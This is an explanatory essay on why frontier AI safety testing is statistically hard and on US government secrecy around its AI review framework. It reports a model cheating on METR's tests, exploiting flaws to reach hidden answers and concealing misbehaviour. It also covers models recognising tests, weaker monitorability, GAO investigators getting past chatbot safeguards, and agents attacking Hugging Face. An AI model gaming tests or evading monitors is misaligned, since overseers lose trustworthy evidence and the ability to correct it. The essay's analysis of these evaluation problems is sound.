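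Fixed tests can also be gamed, because a company that has the questions can train its model to pass them without making it safer. Gray Swan, which tests AI models, keeps its questions private so that they stay out of training data. The risk of gaming is a strong reason to hide the questions but gives little reason to hide the pass mark, just as a driving examiner can publish how many mistakes fail a candidate without publishing the route.

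The science of measuring these risks is also immature. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that setting thresholds for cyber risk and testing against them is still difficult. Companies have not agreed on what to compare a model with when they measure the risk it adds, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls an open question. A legislature that wrote an answer into law now could get it badly wrong.

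Testing methods are already good enough for some comparisons between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes running the same attacks on four frontier models under the same conditions. The testers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest models and none in the two strongest. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 tries on Astra and 12 on Gemini. Real attempts are not independent, and a company may ban the user first. Officials with these figures would still need someone to decide what success rate is acceptable.

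### The case against

A developer can't plan to meet a requirement if it learns the standard only after building the model. De Mooy argues that developers should be able to predict, before training ends, whether a model will face government review. She also points out that a company can't meaningfully challenge a decision it doesn't understand. So although vague rules give developers more freedom, they also give officials more power over them.

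Vague requirements also make developers harder to hold to account. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. The state could show that a company missed its target of keeping successful attacks below 1%, but probably not that it failed to "sufficiently minimize" risk. So the law gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises, even if their lawyers are acting in good faith.

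Deciding how much risk is acceptable also takes more than technical judgment. In its 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum said that deciding which trade-offs are acceptable requires public discussion. Until someone outside the companies decides, each company in effect decides for everyone who might be harmed.

The arguments for flexibility mostly apply to tests. They don't justify leaving out of a policy how certain a company must be before it acts, or letting the company reword a threshold while it decides whether a model crosses it. Companies could set the required certainty and the wording of the threshold in advance and still replace an outdated test.

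### Would encryption rules be a good model?

De Mooy suggests using export controls on encryption as a model. For decades the US government published the key lengths at which its controls applied but kept its assessment methods classified. Companies could work out their obligations without learning how American spies broke codes. By contrast, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the threshold for covered frontier models is classified, and that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

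Key length suits this treatment unusually well. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, and a 56-bit key already has about 72 quadrillion possible values. An engineer can read the length from the design before the product is sold. A model's hacking ability can't be read from its design, and it may change when someone gives the model better tools.

The closest equivalent to key length in AI is training compute, which governments already publish. Key length had similar weaknesses. A product with a long key can still be insecure because of a programming mistake, and faster computers made keys of a given length easier to break. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a 56-bit key in less than three days. US export rules still use 56 bits as a dividing line for common kinds of encryption because exporters can use it to determine which rules apply, even though it no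 longer marks the limit of what a government can break.

The comparison therefore supports publishing a simple rule for which models need review. It helps much less with deciding which of those models are too dangerous to release, because no one has found a number that predicts danger as well as key length predicted how much work it took to try every key. De Mooy's proposal would go a little further than compute by having the government name the abilities that trigger a review, such as carrying out cyberattacks automatically. A developer would then know what to test for, although it might still disagree with the NSA about whether its model had that ability.

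## Why is safety hard to prove even with full access?

A government could struggle to show that a model was safe even if it had a clear pass mark, a version of the model without safeguards, the model's full reasoning and several months for testing. If a model breaks into a well-defended network once, testers know that it can, but a hundred failed attempts show only that it failed with the tools, instructions and budget they gave it. Somebody else may get better results.

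### What a thousand clean tests prove

Testers who never get past a safeguard can still calculate how often an attack on it might succeed. Suppose an attack has a true success rate of *p*, and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect another. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The *95% upper bound* is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%. If the true rate were any higher, testers would very probably have seen at least one success. Solving for *p* gives:

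p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than a few dozen attempts, this is close to 3/n.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Successes in ten million attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 2.6 million |
| 100 | 2.95% | 295,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero if the model lacks the ability. But testers can't distinguish zero from 0.3% with a thousand clean tests. To bring the bound down to one success in ten million attempts, they would need about 30 million clean tests.

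How much this matters depends on the harm. Ten million people may well try to get a chatbot to write a misleading advert, but far fewer will ask it for help with a pathogen. Even if only 1,000 people ever asked for that help, a rate of 0.3% would mean about three successes. Most governments could not accept that, although they could tolerate three more misleading adverts.

### Attackers who learn

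The formula treats every attempt as a random draw from the same bag, but neither testers nor attackers work that way.

Testers often try variations on the same idea. If a team tries 50 variations on each of 20 ideas, and the variations on an idea tend to succeed or fail together, the 1,000 attempts are closer to 20 independent ones. The upper bound on the success rate is then about 14%, not 0.3%.

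Attackers learn from their failures and from each other. Suppose one request in 10,000 gets past a safeguard, and does so every time. A thousand random tests would miss it about 90% of the time, and the testers would correctly report that the success rate was probably below 0.3%. If someone then finds the request and posts it online, everyone who copies it will succeed, although the model hasn't changed.

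More work can also overturn an expert's first conclusion. OpenAI acknowledged that CAISI at first dismissed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent that it later turned into a working attack. If CAISI had stopped after its first analysis, it would have unknowingly given officials an incorrect report.

Developers also adapt by banning accounts and repairing safeguards, so a determined attacker may get far fewer attempts than a tester. A fixed set of tests can therefore make a product look safer or more dangerous than it is.

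### Ten runs on a cyber range

When a model succeeds at a task, testers need many more runs to learn how often it will succeed. Long tests are expensive, so testers usually have only a few runs. On one of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, a model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs. In a later test, the figure was 6 of 10.

A rise from 3 successes in 10 runs to 6 in 10 does not show that the true success rate has doubled. The exact 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with a result, runs from 7% to 65% for the first result and from 26% to 88% for the second, so any rate between 26% and 65% fits both. Even if the true rate had stayed at around 50%, results at least this far apart would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Testers would need about 42 runs in each test to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%.

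An improvement is still plausible despite the overlap, because AISI later found large differences between successive models when it tested them on other networks, but ten runs are too few to measure it.

A test in which 3 of 10 attack attempts succeed is enough for some decisions, such as whether to warn infrastructure operators, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. Even if the true success rate were 7%, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. An official who wants to know how fast attacks are getting easier learns much less from the same test.

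### GAO's test of four chatbots

No current generative AI system is immune to misuse, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress. GAO tested this claim on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling the companies, and published the results on 18 November.

GAO investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and two to an attack on the electrical grid, MeriTalk reports. The tests triggered safeguards on all four, including refusals, deleted information and account suspensions. The investigators still got past these safeguards and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. GAO did not publish its methods or name the chatbots that produced each plan.

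The share of safe replies is a poor measure of protection when an attacker needs only a few unsafe ones. One company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and found that about a third had produced harmless answers, a third refusals and a third suggestions of something less harmful, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. GAO's Kevin Walsh said that investigators had still got the information they were after. An official who saw only the company's proportions would think the safeguards had worked almost perfectly.

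GAO tested each chatbot only once. One success in one test is compatible with anything from a 5% to a 100% chance that a similar investigator would succeed. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the trials were too few for statistical significance and that nobody could use the results to compare the companies. A government could not use the results to decide which of the four needed restricting.

GAO described the plans as "largely viable" after consulting experts and visiting sites. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* notes some mistakes, including inaccurate maps and an attack date that didn't match any scheduled event. Investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. OpenAI asked GAO to specify which details had come from ChatGPT.

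Anthropic's more basic objection was that GAO had no comparison group working without AI, so it had not measured *uplift*, the extra help a person gets from a model compared with other tools. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any speed advantage was outside its remit. Senator Hassan, who requested the study, had asked how people could misuse commercial AI, and GAO answered that question. But an official deciding whether to restrict a chatbot also needs to know whether a search engine would have been nearly as helpful.

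The companies said they had improved their protections since the tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra generally refused more often or gave safer answers when given the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses. GAO did not independently verify this. Even if OpenAI is right, investigators had written those requests for an older model, and they would have changed them if they had been testing Astra and the requests stopped working.

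Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful material by misrepresenting a request. But it told GAO it could not verify the findings, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says Anthropic also asked for more detail so it could reproduce the findings and perhaps strengthen its safeguards.

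### A biology trial with a comparison group

A randomised trial can supply the comparison that GAO lacked. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people with little laboratory experience, randomly giving 77 of them leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no laboratory instructions. The AI models ran without their safety classifiers.

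Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With only nine completions, the AI group's lower rate provides almost no reassurance. Its true success rate could have been anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's to 2.6 times as high.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is weaker evidence than one from an analysis planned in advance.

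The interval is wide enough to support very different policies. If 20% of novices can complete a task with the internet alone, the share with AI would be about 15% at the bottom of the interval, 28% at the estimate and 52% at the top. An official who wants proof of danger could say that the trial found none, while one who wants proof of safety could reply that it did not rule out a doubling of the success rate.

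The details suggest a small benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step, and the AI group grew cells successfully about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The AI users also came to think less of the models' help, while the internet users increasingly believed AI would have helped them. These changes in opinion are a reason to be careful with studies that ask people how much a model helped, such as Anthropic's November trial of Mythos 5.2.

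A bigger trial would narrow the interval. Suppose AI really made novices 1.42 times as likely to complete all the core tasks, raising the rate from 6.6% to 9.4%. Researchers would need about 3,000 participants for an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard two-sided test. Such a trial would be very expensive, and the models it tested would soon be out of date. Hong and colleagues ran their trial from June to August 2025 and published it in February 2026, less than four months before Anthropic released Mythos 5.

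### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

Even testers with good access and plenty of data may have to choose between very different results. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon is not how long the model can keep running.

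OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, another version without its usual restrictions, and the model's raw reasoning. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some cases, Sol exploited a flaw in the test to get at hidden answers. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

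| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

An employer who wants working software would count cheating as failure. A security official might count some of it as success, since a model that finds an unexpected way through a test may do the same to a company's defences. Excluding attempts that involved cheating avoids that disagreement, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

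METR also had too few hard tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That was a reasonable judgement based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores, but the scores came from OpenAI, which developed Sol. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's report, because METR had seen confidential information. METR said it changed no conclusions because of the review, and warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

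### Models that recognise a test

The arithmetic so far applies only if a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use, and it may not. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment. A model may recognise a test and still behave exactly as it otherwise would, so recognition alone doesn't show that it is deceiving anyone. But testers can no longer assume that good behaviour in the test will continue afterwards.

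Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 tests but recognises 900 of them as tests. Only the other 100 are reliable evidence of how it behaves when it thinks its actions are real. Counting only those 100 raises the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour from 0.3% to about 3%. Testers may also not know which 100 to count.

Testers can search the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, but this works only if the reasoning is informative. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the term *monitorability* for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. OpenAI has reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, so testers can infer less from an absence of suspicious reasoning in Astra than in an older model.

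This makes good behaviour harder to interpret. METR saw Sol cheat and conceal misbehaviour, but found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because it thought OpenAI would probably also notice something worse. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR said, it might become more worried, because the model could have learnt to avoid detection. A developer might reasonably object that on this view neither good nor bad behaviour counts in its favour. METR's answer would be to look beyond the test results. It said that checking whether models are merely getting better at evading monitoring requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which traditional pre-release testing does not provide.

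More realistic tests would help, and so would watching models in real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure by a long-running model during limited internal use, which the company's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It saw this as support for deploying models gradually. Gradual deployment limits the damage from surprises, but it also means the company learns of some dangers only after people have started relying on the model.

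### How a safety case works

No single test can prove that a model is safe, so a developer has to combine several kinds of evidence. It can do this in a safety case, which has three parts. The *claim* is a statement of what is safe, for which use and for how long. The *evidence* consists of test results, records and expert opinion. The *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, including the assumptions it depends on.

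*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. A developer can therefore make a safety case without proving that nothing will go wrong, but somebody must decide which risks are acceptable.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, identify four main types of argument:

- **Inability:** the model could not cause a catastrophe even if someone wanted it to. This is the simplest argument, but it depends on testers having found the model's best performance, and fewer models will qualify as they become more capable.
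- **Control:** the model could cause great harm, but filters, monitoring or isolation would stop it. The developer has to show that these measures would hold against attackers who adapt, and against the model itself.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause harm and could get past the controls, but would not do so. Test recognition is most damaging to this argument, because the main evidence is how the model has behaved.
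- **Deference:** other AI systems that people have good reason to trust judge the model to be safe. This would matter mostly for models too advanced for people to assess, and the developer must first establish that the AI advisers are trustworthy.

A developer will often need more than one of these arguments. For example, OpenAI could argue that Astra was unable to cause some kinds of biological harm, but it could not argue the same about cyberattacks after rating the model Critical.

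### A short example

Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot that, without safeguards, could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The company expects people to make 10,000 attempts to get such help over the next six months. It claims that no more than two will succeed without the company noticing in time. These figures are invented.

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The filter stops at least 99.7% of attempts, so at most 30 get through | An outside team failed in all of its 1,000 attempts |
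| 2. Monitors catch 95% of those within an hour, so one or two go unnoticed | Monitors caught 95 of 100 staged cases |
| 3. An hour of help is not enough to make a pathogen | Three experts judged that a novice would need several weeks of help |

Each step has problems. The experts in step 3 could be wrong. In step 2, the true miss rate could be as high as 11% even with 95 of 100 staged cases caught, which would leave about three attempts unnoticed instead of one or two. The company also assumes that requests that fool the filter are no more likely than others to fool the monitors.

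But step 1 is the weakest. The outside team showed that its own attempts failed, and the company assumes that other people's attempts will fail at the same rate. If someone publishes a request that always gets past the filter, as many as 10,000 attempts could get through instead of 30. Even if the monitors still caught 95% of those 10,000, they would miss 500.

More tests of the same kind would not fix this. The company could instead promise to find and block any published method within a day, and run surprise drills to show that it can. At about 55 attempts a day, a published method would then let about 55 through before it was blocked, and monitors would miss about three of them. That is slightly more than the company's claim allows, but far fewer than 500. The revised argument could still fail if someone kept a method secret.

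The safety case doesn't prove that the chatbot is safe, but a reviewer can use it to see where to look. Before writing it, the company might have paid for another thousand filter tests. Now the company has a reason to spend that money on faster repairs. The reviewer still has to decide whether three unnoticed cases are acceptable, and usually no one has set a limit.

### Should governments require safety cases?

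On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It did not demand full safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

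OpenAI's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigations. They recommend that developers track how often a model recognises that it is in a test, set levels at which they would block the run, keep records that agents cannot alter, and use monitoring that can pause a run automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of finished models by staff or customers. Training is a sensible place to begin, since OpenAI's September incident happened there, but a government would need a separate case that deployment is safe.

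A safety case can also become a way to justify a decision the company has already made. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because those involved assumed the aircraft was safe after 30 years of successful flying, in effect a long series of clean tests. AI developers have an even stronger reason to want a particular answer, because a delay may let a competitor get ahead.

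Independent reviewers can reduce this problem, especially if someone pays them to write the best case against release. They need access to the evidence and enough expertise to challenge it. A safety case that a company writes, reviews and approves itself is a useful planning tool, but a government should give the approval little weight.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises how researchers have adapted safety cases to frontier AI and argues for rethinking their foundations. The comparison with older industries is imperfect. Engineers can often measure how frequently a valve or pump fails and use that figure in the next design, but a new AI model may have abilities its predecessor lacked, and attackers can choose the conditions under which it fails. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its caution, citing new complexity at each level of capability.

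Supporters can reply that developers release models anyway, and that without an imperfect written argument they would usually rely on an unstated one. If a developer has to write down that it is relying on a model not recognising its tests, a reviewer can at least question this. That is a good reason to require the document, but a weaker reason to make release depend on it. Unless the government had said how much uncertainty it would tolerate, a strict reviewer could reject every model and a lenient one could accept every model.

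By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The company's safety advisers may review the decisions, and a board committee of the foundation that controls OpenAI may oversee them, but none of these reviewers works for a government.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a more general rule. Companies would have to prove their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass an agreed capability limit. For the first limit, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on monitorability, because it has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

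OpenAI would set the limits partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published scores for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

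## Why do governments keep their own tests and criteria secret?

Like developers, the US government relies on figures that nobody else can check. It does not publish the tests it uses to decide which models need review, the results it considers dangerous, its review rules or its criteria for giving an organisation early access. Officials say that disclosure would damage national security. That is a strong reason to keep test questions secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold how long a review may last.

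### What the US government keeps secret

Order 14409 required officials to create classified tests and use them to set the threshold for a covered frontier model. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the tests assess a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

The order does not call for secrecy about the voluntary framework, which sets out how a review works. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, is suing for the text, and this point is central to its court filing, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). Officials finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August but would not publish it. One told Axios that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

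Outsiders know about the framework through press reports, collected by Protect Democracy, that cite people briefed on it. According to these people, it covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but does not clearly define either condition. Models that anyone can download are exempt. Officials from several parts of the administration would review a model for up to 30 days. During that time, the model would stay in a high-security environment with a log of everyone who used it, and the company's own employees would have limited access.

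If these accounts are right, a developer could avoid review by letting anyone download its model, the one kind of release that nobody can reverse. The limit on employees would also be a heavier burden than anything in the order's text, because companies use their newest models to build the next ones. The framework may deal with both problems, but only people who have read it can tell.

Those readers include selected companies that met White House officials on 4 August. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of these conversations.

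The government has not published the criteria for choosing trusted partners, the organisations that receive a model before the public does. It has not named the partners or said whether they include foreign governments. De Mooy says the list of partners may be the most consequential part of the process, since researchers and small companies cannot argue that they qualify without knowing the criteria.

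### The halt to CAISI's reports

Until June 2026, CAISI published assessments of the models it tested. In the week after Trump signed Order 14409, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing them while they put the order into effect. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, attributes this to people familiar with the matter. In May, the White House had also told CAISI to take down its announcement of new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

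The same sources described a contest for control, in which some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing and resented Cairncross's growing influence. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's role. CAISI kept testing models for other agencies, so the halt mainly affected outsiders.

Officials finished the framework at the end of July, but the Associated Press reported in November that CAISI still wasn't publishing its research. A pause to draft the rules would not explain the last three months. There was at least one exception, the July assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that CAISI published with its British counterpart. A report on a foreign rival's model may have seemed less sensitive, but one case isn't enough to show that this was CAISI's policy.

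Because of the halt, the public now learns what CAISI finds mainly from developers. The public knows of CAISI's praise for the safeguards on Fable 5, for example, only from Anthropic. A company has good reason to repeat favourable findings but little reason to repeat bad ones, so the public may get a more favourable picture than officials do, even if every statement is true.

In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press. In November, the White House still did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI and instead pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a risk report he had commissioned.

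By then CAISI's place in the government was changing. On 12 October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A Commerce official told The Information that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage CAISI six months earlier. If so, Cairncross already had a say in running CAISI when he told it to stop publishing. On 8 November, the Associated Press described informal reporting to a White House office, which fits this plan, but it did not name the office.

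### The lawsuit over the framework

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from US federal agencies, which can refuse on grounds the law lists. On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and AI companies coordinate fixes for software flaws.

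Cairncross's office said it needed more than 20 days because it had few staff to search for the records. The Commerce Department's export control bureau and the Treasury did not acknowledge the request within ten days. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) states that it was not seeking the classified tests or thresholds.

The Office of Science and Technology Policy soon released 132 pages, almost completely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that the pages disclosed little beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions, Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer. They do not show how a review works or which companies agreed to one.

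On 30 October, Cairncross's office refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in response to a narrower request. It supplied an index with a short description of each, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises:

| Withheld records | Length | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security; the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015; privileged advice and deliberation |
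| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 pages | Privileged advice and deliberation |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model early, from 25 June to 17 September | 46 pages | National security; the 2015 Act; confidential business information |

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the refusal came despite an agreement in September. But Protect Democracy's lead lawyer had told Marcus that she expected to agree on a schedule for producing records. The government may have promised an answer by a certain date without promising the documents.

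According to the dates in the index, officials were clearing partners on 25 June, five weeks before they finished the framework, so they chose the first partners under earlier rules or none. The government also says it drew the partner lists from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. That supports OpenAI's account of the GPT-5.6 preview, in which the company proposed names and officials responded, though it doesn't show how often officials rejected a name.

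The national security claim seems inconsistent with the official's August statement that the framework was unclassified, because that ground for refusal applies only to classified information. The official may have been speaking imprecisely, or the government could have classified the text later, which US rules allow in some circumstances even after someone has requested a record. Cairncross's office also said it could not separate out any passage for release.

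The other grounds for secrecy can also be disputed. The 2015 Act protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government, but officials wrote the framework themselves. The protection for deliberation normally covers drafts and advice, not finished rules, though the government also claims a privilege for communications with the president. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims.

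The only record the government identified about the scheme's legal basis was the draft order, which includes discussion involving the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Lawyers' advice often stays confidential for good reason, but here outsiders can't see which law, if any, officials think allows them to run the scheme.

### What other parts of the state receive

Secrecy also keeps information from officials who need it for their work. The table shows what each group is known to receive. Private briefings may provide some of the missing information.

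| Group | Known to receive | Missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | The published order and press statements | The framework and its legal basis, according to Protect Democracy |
| California | Incident reports and risk summaries, from developers | The framework |
| CAISI | Models to test, under agreements with developers | Whether its staff can see the NSA's classified threshold |
| Commerce and Treasury | Commerce helped clear trusted partners; Treasury was put in charge of setting up GOLD EAGLE | How much of the NSA's test results each one sees |
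| Britain | Models to test, from developers; some joint work with CAISI | The framework, and whether any British body is a trusted partner |

GOLD EAGLE depends on legal protections in the 2015 Act for companies that share information. These protections were due to expire on 30 September, and Congress had to consider renewing them without any published account of who took part in GOLD EAGLE or on what terms. The index of withheld records lists no terms of participation, so officials may never have written any down, or their search may have missed them.

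California's legislature had a similar problem with SB 813, a bill to set up a state commission on AI standards and approve private bodies to verify them. *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (Becker, 2026), a sworn statement supporting the lawsuit, says that no member of the legislature may read the federal framework. Legislators therefore couldn't decide whether to copy it, add to it or depart from it. Federal officials have also suggested that federal law may override state AI laws, so a state could write a rule that conflicts with a policy it has never seen.

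A civilian agency with the right expertise can still be left out. The Wall Street Journal noted that the June memorandum on national security named security officials in its section on AI threats but did not mention CAISI. CAISI may see the classified material anyway, because some of its agreements allow testing in classified settings. But an expert there would need clearance to see the NSA's threshold and permission to challenge any mistake in it.

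### The case for classification

A good test of dangerous knowledge contains some of that knowledge. To find out whether a model can break into a military network, testers may need to build a copy of the network with its real weaknesses. Anyone who obtained the test would learn those weaknesses. A question about a biological weapon may draw on intelligence about a foreign programme, so publishing it could expose the source. Even a harmless question loses its value as a test once it enters a model's training data.

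If developers knew the threshold for review, they could evade it. Suppose the NSA sets it at solving 15 of 20 hacking exercises. A developer could train its model to fail six of them and release it without review, though the model could still hack just as well outside the test. Foreign governments might also learn from the threshold which attacks American defenders fear most.

Published test results can help an adversary choose what to steal or attack. If they showed that an unreleased American model could reliably break into a common kind of industrial controller, a foreign intelligence agency would learn that the model's weights are worth a major operation to steal and that the controllers are worth attacking. Officials would reasonably want the controllers repaired before they publish the results. Car safety regulators publish their crash tests, as the Associated Press observed, but those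 results don't help anyone cause a crash.

The names of trusted partners would be useful to spies too, who could look for the partner with the weakest security and reach the model through it. Competitors would also like to know the names, because the partners are the developers' customers. Companies might tell the government less if they expected rivals to read what they disclosed.

A more general argument for secrecy is that facts which may each seem harmless can be revealing together. The date of a review, the length of a delay and the name of a partner, for example, could together show that a new model had unusual abilities in one field. Officials who have seen the intelligence are better placed than a judge or a campaigner to notice such combinations.

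### Which secrets these arguments support

De Mooy accepts that security reviews are reasonable and that some technical detail should stay classified. She draws the line at technical findings, and would publish the fact that a review took place, its length and its outcome. Applied item by item, the arguments come out roughly like this:

| Item | Where secrecy is justified | Where the case weakens |
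|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | While the test is in use, or if they describe a working attack | Old, harmless questions |
| Methods | Details of tools, networks and intelligence sources | The number of attempts, the hours allowed and whether the safeguards were on |
| Threshold | An exact score on a fixed test | The kinds of ability that lead to a review |
| Results | Before release, or while defenders are repairing a flaw | General results for a model that anyone can test |
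| Trusted partners | Their names, while they have a model that others lack | The criteria for choosing them |
| The fact, length and outcome of a review | Briefly, if they would reveal an unannounced model | After release |

Publishing the category of capability that triggers a review gives developers much less help in gaming the threshold than publishing the score that triggers it. If the government announced that it reviews models able to take over a corporate network without human help, a developer could avoid review by building a model that really can't do this, which is what the government wants. Developers could also hide the ability during the test, but they can try that whether or not they know the category.

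How much a government reveals by publishing test results depends a lot on what is already public. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that the model had reached the company's Critical level for hacking. After that, a foreign government would have learned almost nothing from an official statement that Astra was good at hacking, but it would still have learned a lot from a statement about which American systems Astra had broken into.

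### The objections

The most practical objection to secrecy is that mistakes in secret tests can go unnoticed. The UK AI Security Institute disclosed the faulty router setting in its December test, so readers could allow for it. A similar fault in a classified test might lead officials to delay a model for no reason, or a wrong answer key might lead them to clear a dangerous one. Independent experts with security clearance could check the work without making it public. But an expert inside the NSA would be checking the work of their own director, who both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it.

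Protect Democracy adds that secrecy hampers researchers outside government. About six weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis. Researchers trying to prevent another such attack don't know whether the government's review tests for the same failure. They may repeat officials' work or wrongly assume that officials are doing work nobody has started.

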